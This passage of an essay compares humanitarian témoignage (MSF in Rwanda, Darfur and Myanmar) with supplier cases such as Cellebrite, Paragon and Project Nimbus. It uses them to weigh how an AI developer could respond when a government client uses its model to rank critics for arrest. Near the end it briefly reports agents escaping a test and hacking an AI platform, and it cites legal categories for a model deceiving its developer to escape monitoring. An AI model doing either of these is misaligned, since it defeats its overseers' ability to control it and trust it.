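The expulsion left MSF's patients without their doctors, but other agencies remained in Ethiopia. They included MSF's Belgian section, whose staff had not seen any forced transfers and which took no public position. Aid organisations can divide the work in this way, with one speaking out and leaving while the rest stay and feed people. The same arrangement would be much less comforting among AI developers, because if one denounces the ministry and loses the contract while a rival stays, the rival's model can continue ranking the ministry's critics.

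### The Rwandan camps, 1994 and 1995

After the genocide, many of the perpetrators fled to Zaire and Tanzania with hundreds of thousands of other Rwandans, some of whom they had threatened into coming. The perpetrators soon controlled the refugee camps. *Rwandan Refugee Camps in Zaire and Tanzania 1994-1995* (Binet, 2026) describes how they then diverted massive amounts of aid, threatened refugees who wanted to go home, and prepared to reconquer Rwanda. In November 1994 the aid organisations in Zaire asked the UN Security Council for an international police force to separate the refugees from the killers, but the appeal failed.

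MSF's sections then disagreed about whether to stay. The French section left Zaire in November and Tanzania in December, and explained publicly that its aid was strengthening the perpetrators and making them look legitimate. By then the cholera epidemic that had brought MSF there was contained, which made it easier to leave. The Belgian, Dutch and Spanish sections stayed because the refugees still needed care and because they thought they had more options to try. The Belgians worked to reduce the leaders' control over the aid, and the Dutch documented conditions to lobby governments. In July 1995 both decided to end their programmes too, since nothing had improved, and they left at the end of the year.

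Neither approach broke the leaders' control. By leaving, the French section stopped adding to that control, but it also abandoned refugees who had no say in who ran the camps. In November 1994, the sections that stayed could reasonably argue that working from the inside might succeed, but that argument was much weaker by the following summer.

### Darfur, 2003 to 2009

In 2003, after rebels took up arms in Darfur, Sudan's government and a militia it supported, the Janjaweed, began bombing the region's people and burning their villages. MSF's Belgian section interviewed refugees across the border in Chad and measured how many people had died. That December, MSF's directors of operations blocked publication of the section's report because they feared losing their chance to get into Darfur (Binet, 2024, *MSF and Darfur 2003-2009*). MSF circulated some of the findings to aid organisations and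 UN agencies, and briefed journalists. From February 2004 it publicly called for more aid, but some staff regretted that it did not denounce the violence.

On 19 March, the UN's humanitarian coordinator for Sudan publicly compared Darfur to Rwanda. Other officials and human rights groups joined in, and by late May Sudan was easing its visa restrictions. By late 2004 MSF had more than 200 foreign staff in Darfur and was serving about 600,000 people. In most camps, death and malnutrition rates fell below the emergency threshold in early 2005. Weissman thinks international pressure contributed to both the improved access and a significant fall in violence.

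This is probably the best evidence in MSF's history that exposure can help. But MSF benefited mostly from someone else's decision to speak. The pressure also went well beyond embarrassment, since the Security Council threatened sanctions and three countries offered troops. A developer that exposes a ministry can't bring that kind of pressure unless governments take up the case.

The campaign also went further than MSF wanted. American activists called the killing genocide and demanded military intervention, which MSF's French leaders expected to be a disaster. In June 2004 the French section's president told Le Monde that the accusation of genocide was misplaced. He had not consulted the other sections, some of which doubted that MSF should comment on the question at all. Allies of the Sudanese government tried to exploit his statement, while critics accused MSF of complicity in Sudan's policies.

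The Dutch section's paper on rape is the hardest case for defenders of confidential engagement. The section had meant to use its evidence for lobbying, but decided to publish after MSF's complaints to the authorities about the rape of women in prisons led to further rapes of some of the same women. A private complaint can reveal to an abuser who has talked, without giving anyone else a reason to protect those people.

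The four-page paper came out in March 2005. Other MSF sections questioned the strength of its medical evidence. A visit by the UN secretary-general revived interest in the subject, and at the end of May Sudan arrested two of the Dutch section's coordinators and charged them with spying, publishing false reports and crimes against the state. It dropped the charges on 18 June. MSF's campaign on their behalf had meanwhile drawn more attention to the rapes.

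Four years later, on 4 March 2009, the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for the arrest of Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir. His government then expelled MSF's French and Dutch sections and about ten other aid organisations, accusing them of cooperating with the Court. MSF denied this and had negotiated exemptions from testifying, although some people in the Dutch section had questioned the policy of not sharing information. The French section had publicly rejected the genocide charge but was expelled anyway. A few days before the expulsions, the government had ordered both sections out of sites in Darfur, just as their staff were starting to organise treatment for a meningitis outbreak.

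During the closure, MSF's staff endured looting, extortion and threats, and the authorities refused some of them exit visas. MSF kept quiet about this for weeks, hoping to be allowed to return. Weissman writes that since 2009 MSF has been more hesitant than ever to speak out.

MSF sometimes agrees in writing not to speak out. When Sri Lanka's army defeated the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group, in early 2009, MSF agreed to make no public statement without the government's explicit approval, according to Brauman. It did so to keep some chance of treating survivors of the bombing, which killed tens of thousands of civilians. A developer that signs a broad confidentiality clause gives up the same freedom for a contract, possibly years before it finds any misuse.

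### The Rohingya, 1992 to 2014

MSF's work with the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, was much closer to the ICRC's method. In 1992 more than 250,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. MSF treated refugees there and mostly raised their situation with officials privately, though it publicly criticised forced returns in 1993 and 1995.

The Dutch section was quieter still inside Myanmar. Its staff in Rakhine state, where most Rohingya lived, built a database of incidents of persecution and shared it with human rights organisations, but MSF never published it. The country coordinator strongly opposed any public statement. Internal strategy memos could not include the words "ethnic cleansing" or even "stateless", according to *MSF and the Rohingya 1992-2014* (Binet, 2026).

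MSF's international president, Christos Christou, attributes the silence to fear of losing access to patients, including a large group with HIV who depended on MSF for treatment. This was a serious reason, since people with HIV can die if their treatment stops. But the number of these patients grew every year that MSF stayed, so speaking out could have put more of them at risk. Managers in Amsterdam tried to freeze the expansion, but staff in Myanmar ignored them. A developer's dependence on a client can grow in the same way, although lost revenue is a much weaker excuse for silence than patients' need for medicine.

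In 2006 a new team in Amsterdam decided to speak about the Rohingya from Bangladesh instead. In February 2010 MSF published a report on violence against unregistered refugees there. Binet credits the resulting attention with reducing arrests and violence. In response, the Bangladeshi government monitored and investigated MSF's work more closely and refused to register the organisation. MSF carried on treating patients, so this may be its clearest success, although the evidence that the attention reduced arrests and violence is MSF's own judgement.

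MSF became more outspoken inside Myanmar after violence broke out in Rakhine in June 2012. It issued press releases calling for the victims to have access to healthcare. At a press conference in Yangon in February 2013, it asked for better protection for vulnerable communities and for staff under threat. Late that year, its managers told the national media that Muslims in Rakhine were being denied access to hospitals.

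In January 2014 attackers massacred Rohingya in the village of Du Chee Yar Tan, and journalists and officials asked MSF about the wounded people it had treated. In *Speaking Out*, a podcast series based on MSF's case studies, Rangecroft recounts that the government denied the violence, accused MSF of exaggerating and pressed it for patients' details. On 27 February the government ordered MSF's Dutch section to stop all its work in Myanmar. Devpolicy's *MSF on shaky ground in Myanmar after suspension order* (2014) attributes the suspension to earlier accusations that the section favoured the Rohingya. MSF said tens of thousands of vulnerable people in Rakhine now faced a medical crisis.

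MSF then said little in public and privately asked foreign governments to put pressure on Myanmar. A day later, the authorities limited the ban to Rakhine. MSF's managers decided to protect the projects elsewhere, even if that meant losing Rakhine. MSF resumed work there in early 2015 but never regained the access it had before June 2012.

Two decades of caution let MSF provide a lot of medical care, but the government still suspended it once it began to speak more openly. Nor did caution prevent the violence of 2017, when attackers killed at least 6,700 Rohingya by MSF's estimate and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. Nobody can know whether earlier publicity would have helped, and members of MSF still argue about the choices it made in 2014.

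### Errors and suspicions

MSF's 1980 campaign on Cambodia is a warning to check the evidence before speaking out. Its leaders believed that the country was starving and that the government installed by Vietnam was diverting aid. They announced a "March for Survival", and on 6 February about a hundred people, including Joan Baez, walked to the Cambodian border from Thailand with a food convoy. Journalists outnumbered the marchers, and the border guards turned everyone back.

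MSF learned several years later that there had been no famine. The refugees who reached Thailand were malnourished, but they were not typical of people inside Cambodia. When people told Malhuret to stay out of politics, he had asked whether they would have ignored Auschwitz. That comparison must have made it difficult for anyone to ask how many Cambodians were hungry.

Politics also affected what MSF chose to denounce. In Afghanistan in the 1980s, it condemned the Soviet army's bombing but did not openly criticise the resistance fighters who obstructed its work. It received money from an American foundation set up to promote democracy abroad. Reporting only one side's crimes gives the accused an easy excuse to ignore the report, even if the crimes are real, as the bombing was. A developer that exposed misuse only by its home government's rivals would also be suspected of bias.

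MSF made a similar mistake about evidence after an explosion hit the courtyard of al-Ahli Hospital in Gaza City on 17 October 2023. It quickly blamed the Israeli army, relying on an account from a staff member there. Others blamed a rocket fired by a Palestinian armed group. MSF's French and German sections corrected their posts, while other sections disagreed about whether to do so. MSF did not state on its international website until May 2024 that it could not determine who was responsible.

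Bussotti and colleagues, who all work in communications for MSF's French section, explain that MSF cannot investigate attacks itself, so it relies on a "deep conviction" based on staff accounts, the number and type of injuries, patients' statements and other sources its staff can check. They accept that MSF must change its position if new evidence contradicts it. MSF's sections had already disagreed over whether a deep conviction was enough to blame Russia for destroying a hospital in Syria in 2016, and the Saudi air force for destroying one in Yemen in 2015. In the Syrian case, the French section commissioned Forensic Architecture, a research group, which matched the timing of the attack to the movements of Russian aircraft.

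Doctors know what the injuries are but have to infer who caused them, whereas the developer in the invented case knows who asked for the list but has to infer what happened to the people on it. The developer could truthfully say that officials had asked the model to pick critics for arrest, but it would repeat MSF's mistake if it said that the model had caused the critics' imprisonment.

### Speaking amid disinformation

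Governments have always accused aid organisations of bias, but social media spreads the accusations faster and further. After two MSF employees were killed in Burkina Faso in February 2023, the president of MSF's French section said that MSF needed to talk to all parties to the conflict to find out what had happened. Social media users accused MSF of spying for France and supporting terrorism. A French newspaper later claimed that some MSF members were complicit with Hamas and contacted MSF's financial partners to tell them, but this had little effect on MSF's funding.

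MSF answers its accusers with published questions and answers, visits to its projects and meetings with influential people. Bussotti and colleagues concede that such efforts on social media are trivial compared with an organised campaign. Insisting on its impartiality can make things worse, because many of its accusers are angry that it treats the wounded from every side.

These conditions make mistakes more damaging and put witnesses under pressure to speak before they have checked. After the al-Ahli episode, the French section began systematically recording attacks on medical care in Gaza, using first-hand observations and staff accounts. It wanted to counter Israeli denials and give researchers and journalists evidence of patterns over time. South Africa cited some of this work in its case against Israel at the International Court of Justice. Such careful documentation is probably more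 useful than a quick accusation, though it does little for the people in a hospital when it is attacked.

Documentation is particularly difficult for the developer. The most convincing proof would be the ministry's requests, but those name the people the ministry wants to arrest, and publishing them could expose those people to further harm. If the developer removes the names, the ministry can say that the developer made the requests up.

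### Staff who stay behind

When an employer denounces a government, its foreign staff can usually leave the country, but its local staff often can't. During the Chechen wars, Russian forces drove out MSF's international staff while its national staff kept working, and MSF had to find a way to publicise what it had seen without endangering those still working there. When armed men kidnapped some of its workers, MSF had to decide whether to stay quiet until they were free. It stayed quiet in Darfur in March 2009, when militiamen held five members of its Belgian section's team for two days.

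The authorities in Myanmar jailed six MSF employees from June 2012 and held the last of them for three years. MSF postponed a report on segregation in Rakhine, planned for September 2013, partly because two of the employees were still in prison. It cancelled the report in March 2014 after several revisions and much internal argument.

A government can therefore try to silence an organisation by detaining its staff. AI developers are vulnerable to similar pressure if they have offices in a client's country or employees whose families live there. The risk may justify delaying disclosure, or issuing a statement from head office that doesn't reveal who found the misuse. But if developers always stay silent when an employee is detained, officials have a reason to detain one.

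### What MSF's studies say about results

MSF began planning its Speaking Out studies in 1998, when its governing council decided that contexts varied too much for strict guidelines on témoignage (bearing witness) and that the movement needed better institutional memory. Binet compiles the studies chronologically from documents and interviews. They are meant to establish what people knew and argued at the time, without judging the decisions, so they don't provide rules for when to speak out.

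They do show how often timing went wrong. Some in MSF came to see the blocked Darfur report as a missed opportunity. A review after the 2009 expulsions found that the way MSF made decisions about communications had been a mess, and the expelled sections complained that those still in Darfur hadn't passed on their press releases. Delay gives an organisation time to check its facts, but it also gives the managers most afraid of expulsion more chances to weaken or stop a report.

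The studies are less helpful on whether statements worked. A fall in arrests after a report may be due to the report, to diplomats who were already pressing the government, or to chance, and a case history cannot separate these explanations. People also remember successes more easily than failures. Throughout 1997 MSF publicly condemned the massacres of Rwandan refugees in Zaire, to little effect. Binet says that in the 1990s MSF's members were still "thinking or dreaming" that the international community would act if they spoke out, and they also learned that their presence did not protect anyone.

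MSF did not initially want outsiders to read the studies. MSF's *Temoignage Case Binder (TCB) / Speaking Out Case Studies* reproduces a 2004 resolution in which the Belgian section's board demanded that the studies stay internal. The board warned that managers would "only report banalities" if field reports became public. MSF restricted access for years and began putting the full studies online in September 2013, after asking interviewees for permission. The board's worry resembles the ICRC's argument that officials speak more frankly in private. A developer that promises to publish its findings should expect its investigators to write more guardedly.

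## The case for restricting or ending the service

Relief agencies such as the ICRC and MSF debate whom to tell about an abuse because telling someone is most of what they can do about it. An AI developer can also stop providing the tool, which makes it more like an arms dealer or a telephone company. On this view, its first duty is to stop contributing to the harm, whatever it says in public. An arms dealer who learned that police were firing his rifles at demonstrators would deserve little credit for raising the matter privately while continuing to supply them.

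At least one court has treated suppliers as participants in misuse. In February 2026 a Greek court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, which sold the spyware used against the journalist Thanasis Koukakis. *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) describes this as the first criminal conviction of its kind in Europe. The sentences are on hold until an appeal, and nobody has identified the people who ordered the surveillance.

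### The UN's principles for business

Supporters of this view usually cite the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. The principles create no new obligations in international law. They set a standard of conduct for every business that goes beyond compliance with local law, so the developer can't excuse itself under them on the grounds that the ministry's ranking is legal in its own country.

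What a company should do depends on how it is involved in the harm:

- If it causes the harm through its own activities, it should stop.
- If it contributes to a harm, it should stop contributing, then use its leverage to reduce whatever harm remains as far as it can.
- If it hasn't contributed, but a business relationship directly links its products or services to the harm, it should try to prevent or reduce the harm. How it does so depends on the circumstances.

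A company's "activities" include its omissions, and a "business relationship" can be with a state, so government clients are covered.

The last category is complicated. The company should consider how much leverage it has over the client, how severe the abuse is, how crucial the relationship is to its business, and whether ending the relationship would itself harm people. If it has leverage, it should use it. If it has too little, it may be able to get more, for instance by offering the client training or by acting together with others. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship.

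A company has some leeway if the relationship is "crucial", meaning that it provides something essential to the business that the company can't reasonably get elsewhere. This describes the only supplier of a rare metal better than it describes a customer. The ministry provides money, which a developer can usually get from someone else. Even in a crucial relationship, the company needs to see change sooner if the abuse is worse. While it stays, it should be able to show what it is doing about the abuse and accept the reputational, financial and legal consequences.

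### Is the developer contributing?

In the invented case, the police make the arrests, so the developer doesn't cause them. The developer might argue that it is only linked to them, because it sold a general-purpose model and the ministry broke terms that forbade this use. That was a fair description until the employee read the requests. It is much less convincing now that the developer knows the model is still sorting the petition signatures and writing the rankings.

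The UN text doesn't mark exactly where being linked to a harm becomes contributing to it. But according to *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end use*, guidance from the UN Human Rights Office's B-Tech project, a technology company can cause or contribute to a harm that a third party commits with its product. It is hard to see knowingly supplying a made-to-order list of people to arrest as anything less than contributing.

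The answer determines whether the developer can keep serving the ministry while the two negotiate. If the developer is contributing to the harm, it should stop producing the rankings before negotiating. If it is only linked to the harm, it can try persuasion first. Even then it should act quickly, because the UN judges a harm's severity by its scale, its scope and whether it can be remedied, and a petitioner cannot get back a year spent in prison.

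A contributor still has responsibilities after it stops, because the ministry still has the old lists. The developer should press the ministry to delete them and help remedy any harm the lists have already done. A company merely linked to a harm has no responsibility to provide a remedy, so developers have an obvious reason to prefer that description.

The developer may also face legal risk. Most countries prohibit complicity in a crime, and according to the UN's commentary, some can hold companies criminally liable for it. International case law mostly defines aiding and abetting as knowingly giving practical help or encouragement that substantially affects a crime. The employee's discovery would meet the knowledge requirement. But there also has to be a crime, and jailing a petitioner under a bad law may not count as one.

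The UN's standard for publicity is less demanding than MSF's. Under it, a company should be prepared to explain how it has dealt with a harm, especially when the people affected or their representatives raise it. The company should give outsiders enough information to judge its response, without endangering those people or its staff or breaching legitimate commercial confidentiality. A developer could meet this standard by saying that it had found a government client using its system to select peaceful critics for arrest and had blocked that use. It might not have to name the client.

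### How far the humanitarian comparison holds

The biggest difference between a developer and a relief agency is who loses when it withdraws. If the ICRC stops visiting a prison or MSF closes a clinic, the prisoners or patients lose the help they were getting. If a developer stops ranking people for arrest, the loss falls on the ministry that used the rankings.

The money also runs the other way. A relief agency spends its donors' money to stay, whereas the client pays the developer to stay.

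A developer also lacks the ICRC's treaty mandate and legal immunity. No one has appointed it to protect a ministry's critics, and the ministry has no treaty obligation to listen to the developer's concerns.

AI developers and aid workers are more alike in what they risk by acting. A developer usually sees a client's requests only while the client keeps sending them, so it can no longer see the abuse after cutting the client off, much as an aid worker can't after being expelled. The developer may also have staff in the country, and the Global Network Initiative says staff safety is the first concern for most companies operating directly in a conflict zone. Like an aid worker, the developer also knows only part of what happened.

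These similarities are good reasons to plan a withdrawal carefully and be cautious about what to announce, but they are weak reasons to keep producing the lists.

Ending a service, though, sometimes hurts the people it is meant to protect. When Russia invaded Ukraine, the internet company Cloudflare defended Ukrainian government websites but resisted calls to cut off Russia, so that ordinary Russians could still get information from outside. The Ethical Trading Initiative, which works on labour conditions in supply chains, defines "responsible disengagement" as withdrawing partly or fully while identifying, preventing and reducing any harm the withdrawal may cause. If the ministry also uses the model to handle emergency calls, the developer should block the rankings but let the emergency use continue.

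### Cellebrite in Serbia

Cellebrite, an Israeli company, sells police forces equipment that can extract a phone's contents without the passcode. In December 2024, Amnesty International reported that Serbian police and intelligence had used it on activists and journalists. According to The Record, police detained one of them, the investigative reporter Slaviša Milanov, at a traffic stop, took him to a station and confiscated his phone. Amnesty found that the authorities had used Cellebrite's equipment to unlock his phone and an activist's, then installed spyware that Amnesty named NoviSpy (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2025, *Cellebrite suspends Serbia as a customer over alleged use of its technology*).

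On 16 December Cellebrite (2024) said it was investigating and was prepared to end its relationship with any agency responsible, but it did not announce a suspension while it investigated. Nine days later, police held a student activist who had tried to attend a ruling-party rally in Belgrade. Amnesty later found that someone had used Cellebrite's tool on the student's phone too, according to SHARE Foundation's *Cellebrite halts use of its forensic tool in Serbia* (2025).

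On 25 February 2025, ten weeks after its first statement, Cellebrite said it had stopped "the relevant customers" from using its products "at this time". It didn't name the customers, publish its findings or say how long the suspension might last. The public therefore can't tell whether Cellebrite cut off every agency that misused the equipment, or whether any of them have regained access.

In Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025), the head of its Security Lab says the decision reinforces Amnesty's findings. Cellebrite is more guarded and refers throughout to "allegations". The company also says its products don't install malware. This is compatible with Amnesty's account, in which Cellebrite's equipment unlocked the phones and a different program did the spying, but it doesn't address Cellebrite's role in making the spying possible.

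Developers can learn most from the ten-week delay. Investigations take time, and Cellebrite had reason not to conclude from one report that a client was guilty. But a temporary suspension would have required much less proof than a termination, and it might have spared the student. It would also have interrupted legitimate police work, since police use the same equipment to extract evidence from murderers' phones. A developer that can block a single kind of request faces a less stark choice.

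Cellebrite's cut-off didn't make the Serbian government friendlier to its critics. On the day the company announced it, police raided the offices of four non-governmental organisations over alleged abuse of American aid money. The raids would show that the cut-off failed if it was meant to reform the government, but not if it was meant to stop Cellebrite's equipment from being used against critics.

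### Paragon in Italy

Paragon apparently moved faster than Cellebrite, but Paragon and the Italian authorities still disagree about how their relationship ended. Here too, outsiders found the abuse. WhatsApp notified the targets, and Citizen Lab, a research lab at the University of Toronto, examined their phones.

In February 2025, after the press had reported that Paragon had halted its contract, an Italian minister told parliament that the contract with the intelligence services was still running. Paragon may have cancelled a different contract, since the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that it had two in Italy, according to SecurityWeek. By June both sides agreed that all the contracts had ended.

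Paragon offered to establish the facts by checking the system logs of the Graphite platforms that Italy's foreign intelligence agency was using, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Paragon, contract with Italy terminated over cancelled case*. Italian intelligence did not accept the offer. The refusal looks bad, but an innocent agency might also have refused, because the logs could have revealed its targets to a foreign company. A developer that proposes an audit to a secretive client should expect a refusal and decide in advance what it will do next.

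Hackers hit the journalist Francesco Cancellato and two immigration activists at the same time in late 2024, which Italian prosecutors think points to a single campaign (Kirchgaessner and Giuffrida, *Italy*, 2026). The parliamentary intelligence committee had found the surveillance of activists lawful, which the activists dispute, while the government denied any part in hacking Cancellato. A single campaign would make that denial harder to believe, though it wouldn't disprove it. In *Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with Paragon Spyware* (2026), John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab asked why earlier official inquiries had failed to confirm that Cancellato was hacked.

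Paragon could probably help to answer that. But *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana* (Violante, June 2026) reported that prosecutors had been waiting months for Paragon to answer formal requests sent through the Israeli authorities, even though the company had repeatedly said in public that it was willing to clear things up. The Israeli government may be partly to blame, as Violante suggests that it protects companies it considers strategic.

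Under the UN principles, a company must typically cooperate with the courts when crimes are alleged, even after it cancels the contract. Paragon took the most urgent step when it stopped supplying the tool, but its former clients' targets still don't know who hacked Cancellato or why.

### Project Nimbus and the contract without a switch

Cellebrite and Paragon could cut off their clients, but Google and Amazon reportedly gave up that power in Project Nimbus, their 2021 cloud deal with Israel. The UN principles also apply to drafting contracts, because a company can raise or lower the risk to human rights at that stage. According to the Global Network Initiative, civil society experts advise companies to include a right to end the contract if a government breaks its terms or international law.

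The leaked documents also describe a secret signal. If a foreign court orders Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and forbids them to say so, they must pay the Israeli government a sum that matches the foreign country's dialling code. A payment of 1,000 shekels would mean the United States, whose code is +1. The contract calls this "special compensation", according to The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*. The Jerusalem Post reports that if even the signal would be illegal, the companies must pay 100,000 shekels within 24 hours. The companies reportedly gave up the power to suspend the client and also agreed to warn it when a foreign authority demanded its data.

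Both companies deny evading any legal obligation. Google has said that Nimbus is "not directed at highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads" and that its standard acceptable-use policy applies. In April 2026 the digital rights group EFF complained that this was hard to reconcile with reports that Israel may use any service in Google's cloud catalogue for any purpose. EFF said Google had declined to resolve the contradiction and had spent more than a year and a half promising to answer its questions without taking any meaningful action. It also said Amazon had ignored its letters.

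Google's lawyers and policy staff reportedly warned that its cloud services could be linked to human rights abuses, and EFF says internal assessments had identified the project's risks before Google signed the contract. A company that foresees misuse and then signs away its right to respond is in a worse position than one that did not foresee it.

EFF wants both companies to suspend or restrict services when there is a credible risk of serious harm, and calls waiting for definitive proof "willful blindness". This standard seems right for a narrow restriction, which can be undone if it proves mistaken, but applying it to the whole contract goes too far. Nimbus serves many Israeli government agencies besides the military, and EFF itself concedes that conclusive public evidence has not emerged for every company. The reported terms are especially damaging because they rule out narrow restrictions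 as well as drastic ones.

### If the client goes to a rival

The ministry can take its lists to another developer, perhaps soon after being cut off. OpenAI agreed to "all lawful use" of its models within 24 hours of the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's line in the sand* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) recounts that after Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025, military officials told Israeli newspapers that the unit had backed up its data beforehand and lost no operational capability. The officials had an interest in saying so, but their claim may be true.

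If the ministry can replace the developer at once, the people on the list gain nothing when the developer leaves, and they may be slightly worse off if the next supplier never reads the requests. A strict consequentialist would have to take that seriously. But most people don't accept this excuse in other settings, because it would clear any accomplice who could have been replaced.

Replacing the service also takes more effort than critics of restriction suggest. The ministry has to find another model that is good enough and whose terms allow the work, and rivals can tighten their terms too. After a backlash inside and outside the company, OpenAI revised its Pentagon deal to prohibit mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. IHRB notes that people doubt whether such clauses will hold, but OpenAI did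 end up with limits it had not insisted on at first.

A developer that leaves quietly makes the problem worse, because the next supplier doesn't know why the ministry wants a new model. This is a practical reason for disclosure, separate from any wish to embarrass the client. Governments can go further than warning suppliers by stopping exports. Amnesty asked for a halt to all exports of surveillance and digital forensics technology to Serbia until it had independent oversight, which would bind Cellebrite's competitors as well.

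### If leaving ends the developer's influence

A developer that has terminated the contract has little left to bargain with, which is a good reason not to start with termination but a fairly weak argument against suspension. A suspended ministry wants its service back, so the developer can require it to delete the lists, explain who ordered them and accept an audit. Amnesty made a similar demand when it called on Cellebrite to overhaul its customer checks before reinstating any customers.

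Talks held while the service is still running tend to have no deadline, and neither side has much reason to finish them while the ministry is getting its rankings and the developer its fees. Confidential engagement may still work after a suspension. It would then be closer to the ICRC's approach, since the ICRC doesn't help run the prisons it raises concerns about.

The developer should preserve the evidence before suspending service, because it will see no new requests afterwards. Paragon's experience suggests that a client may choose to lose the tool rather than let the supplier inspect how it was used. In that case the developer had less influence than it seemed to have, and staying would not have increased it.

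Allison-Hope and Levine point out that a developer's responsibility goes beyond deciding whether to sell. The developer can also limit what its products can do. For example, while continuing the rest of the contract, it could train the model to refuse requests to pick people for arrest. This is the mildest useful restriction, but a determined official may evade it by asking the model to rank the same people by "influence".

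### If states should decide how to defend themselves

Berger, a doctoral researcher at Stanford Law School, accepts that somebody has to restrain state security programmes, but he is uneasy about private companies having "kill switches" over them. He doubts that the companies are well placed to judge the programmes. He asks whether Microsoft, if it objects to mass surveillance on its cloud, should also worry about a spy agency's use of Word or Excel. He warns that security agencies may stop relying on private firms, particularly foreign ones, if those firms can cut off service at will. He also argues that companies have a duty not to terminate lawful and justified programmes, which campaigners seldom mention.

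He argues that companies should be allowed to act anyway because the other checks are weak. Courts in many democracies defer to governments on national security, and agencies under pressure after a failure have strong incentives to spy more. He suggests that companies publish clear rules on what clients may do with their products, and that American lawmakers consider whether their government should have a say in such decisions. The second idea would help little if the American government were the client.

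IHRB agrees with Anthropic that governments and elected representatives should make the strategic decisions about war. But companies still choose their clients, contracts and safeguards. Refusing to do a job is different from forbidding it. If a supplier won't rank a ministry's critics, for example, the ministry can have clerks do it. The distinction weakens as the state becomes more dependent on the company. A company that hosts an army's records and locks the army out overnight during a war has made a military decision, even if unintentionally. It owes such a client notice and time to move its data, unless the data are a product of the abuse.

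The invented ministry can't make much of this objection. Its country is at peace, and the people it wants to arrest signed petitions.

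## The case for telling an authority or an outside monitor

A developer can block the ministry's requests, but it can't make the ministry delete the lists it already has. A judge or a data protection regulator might be able to. This is the main argument for giving the evidence to somebody who has legal power over the client and can read the evidence without publishing it, rather than staying silent or going to the press.

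A regulator can demand the ministry's records and find out whether arrests followed, which the developer can't do and a journalist would find very hard. A confidential report also keeps the petitioners' names out of the newspapers, and it does far less damage than a public accusation if the developer has misread the requests. But the authority may ignore the report, and nobody outside would know.

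### What developers have to report

The two most relevant laws are California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. Legislators wrote neither with abusive clients in mind.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Large developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or sooner if somebody is in imminent danger, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The statute recognises four kinds of incident:

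- Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this leads to death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, with the same result.
- A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.

A catastrophe here is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its controllers.

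The arrest rankings fall well outside the law, because officials direct the model throughout and the police might not kill anyone. Amendments narrowed the law further. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, they limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm and exempted lawful activity by the federal government.

The EU's definition is broader. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, quotes the AI Act's list of "serious incidents", which includes breaches of EU-law obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights". If the ministry belonged to an EU country, jailing someone over a petition might well qualify. But the Act also requires an "incident or malfunctioning" of the system, and a model that ranks people exactly as officials asked has arguably not malfunctioned. DLA Piper notes that industry has complained that these terms are vague. A developer that would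 rather not report can use that vagueness to argue that it doesn't have to.

It is also unclear who would have to report. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* puts the duty on providers of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many police uses. But under Article 25, a client that turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk purpose can become its provider, so the ministry might have to report itself. The duty was to start in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed the Act's high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

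A separate duty applies directly to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Article 55 would probably be the best legal basis for reporting the invented ministry if it were in the EU. The Commission has also said that filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

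None of this helps with a military client, because the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act covers ordinary police work, but a ministry that wants to avoid scrutiny can describe petitioners as a threat to national security, and an outside supplier would struggle to prove otherwise.

In September 2026, British law was unclear enough that the chair of a parliamentary committee had to ask the minister for AI what reporting requirements existed. The chair's letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Legislators mostly worry about models misbehaving rather than clients misusing them.

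### What secrecy law forbids

A developer can report misuse voluntarily unless a contract or law prevents it. Confidentiality clauses usually allow disclosures that a court or statute compels, but that exception doesn't cover voluntary reports. Courts are often reluctant to enforce a clause that conceals a crime, but they may be less sympathetic to a developer that reveals only a client's breach of its terms of use.

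Privacy law is another obstacle. The US Stored Communications Act generally stops companies that carry or store the public's messages from voluntarily disclosing their contents. Its exceptions include emergencies involving danger of death or serious injury. How far the Act covers requests typed to an AI model is unsettled, so a careful lawyer might advise the developer to tell a regulator that it has evidence and wait for a formal demand. Waiting would take time, but the developer could suspend the rankings meanwhile. If the demand comes, the developer, unlike the ICRC, has no right to keep its staff from testifying.

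Misuse is harder to report when the work is classified. American law makes it a crime to give national defence secrets to people who aren't entitled to them, and courts have not accepted a public-interest defence. Contractors' staff can take some complaints about classified programmes to an agency's inspector general, and from there to the intelligence committees in Congress. This gives them an alternative to leaking, but it depends on inspectors whom the president can remove, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen at once in January 2025.

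### Employees who report

The employee who read the ministry's requests may want to report them even if the company doesn't. According to a bill digest in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, SB 53 "creates enhanced whistleblower protections" for staff who report AI safety violations. These protections mainly cover people whose job is to deal with critical safety incidents, and the report must concern a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act, so a report about a list of petitioners would not qualify.

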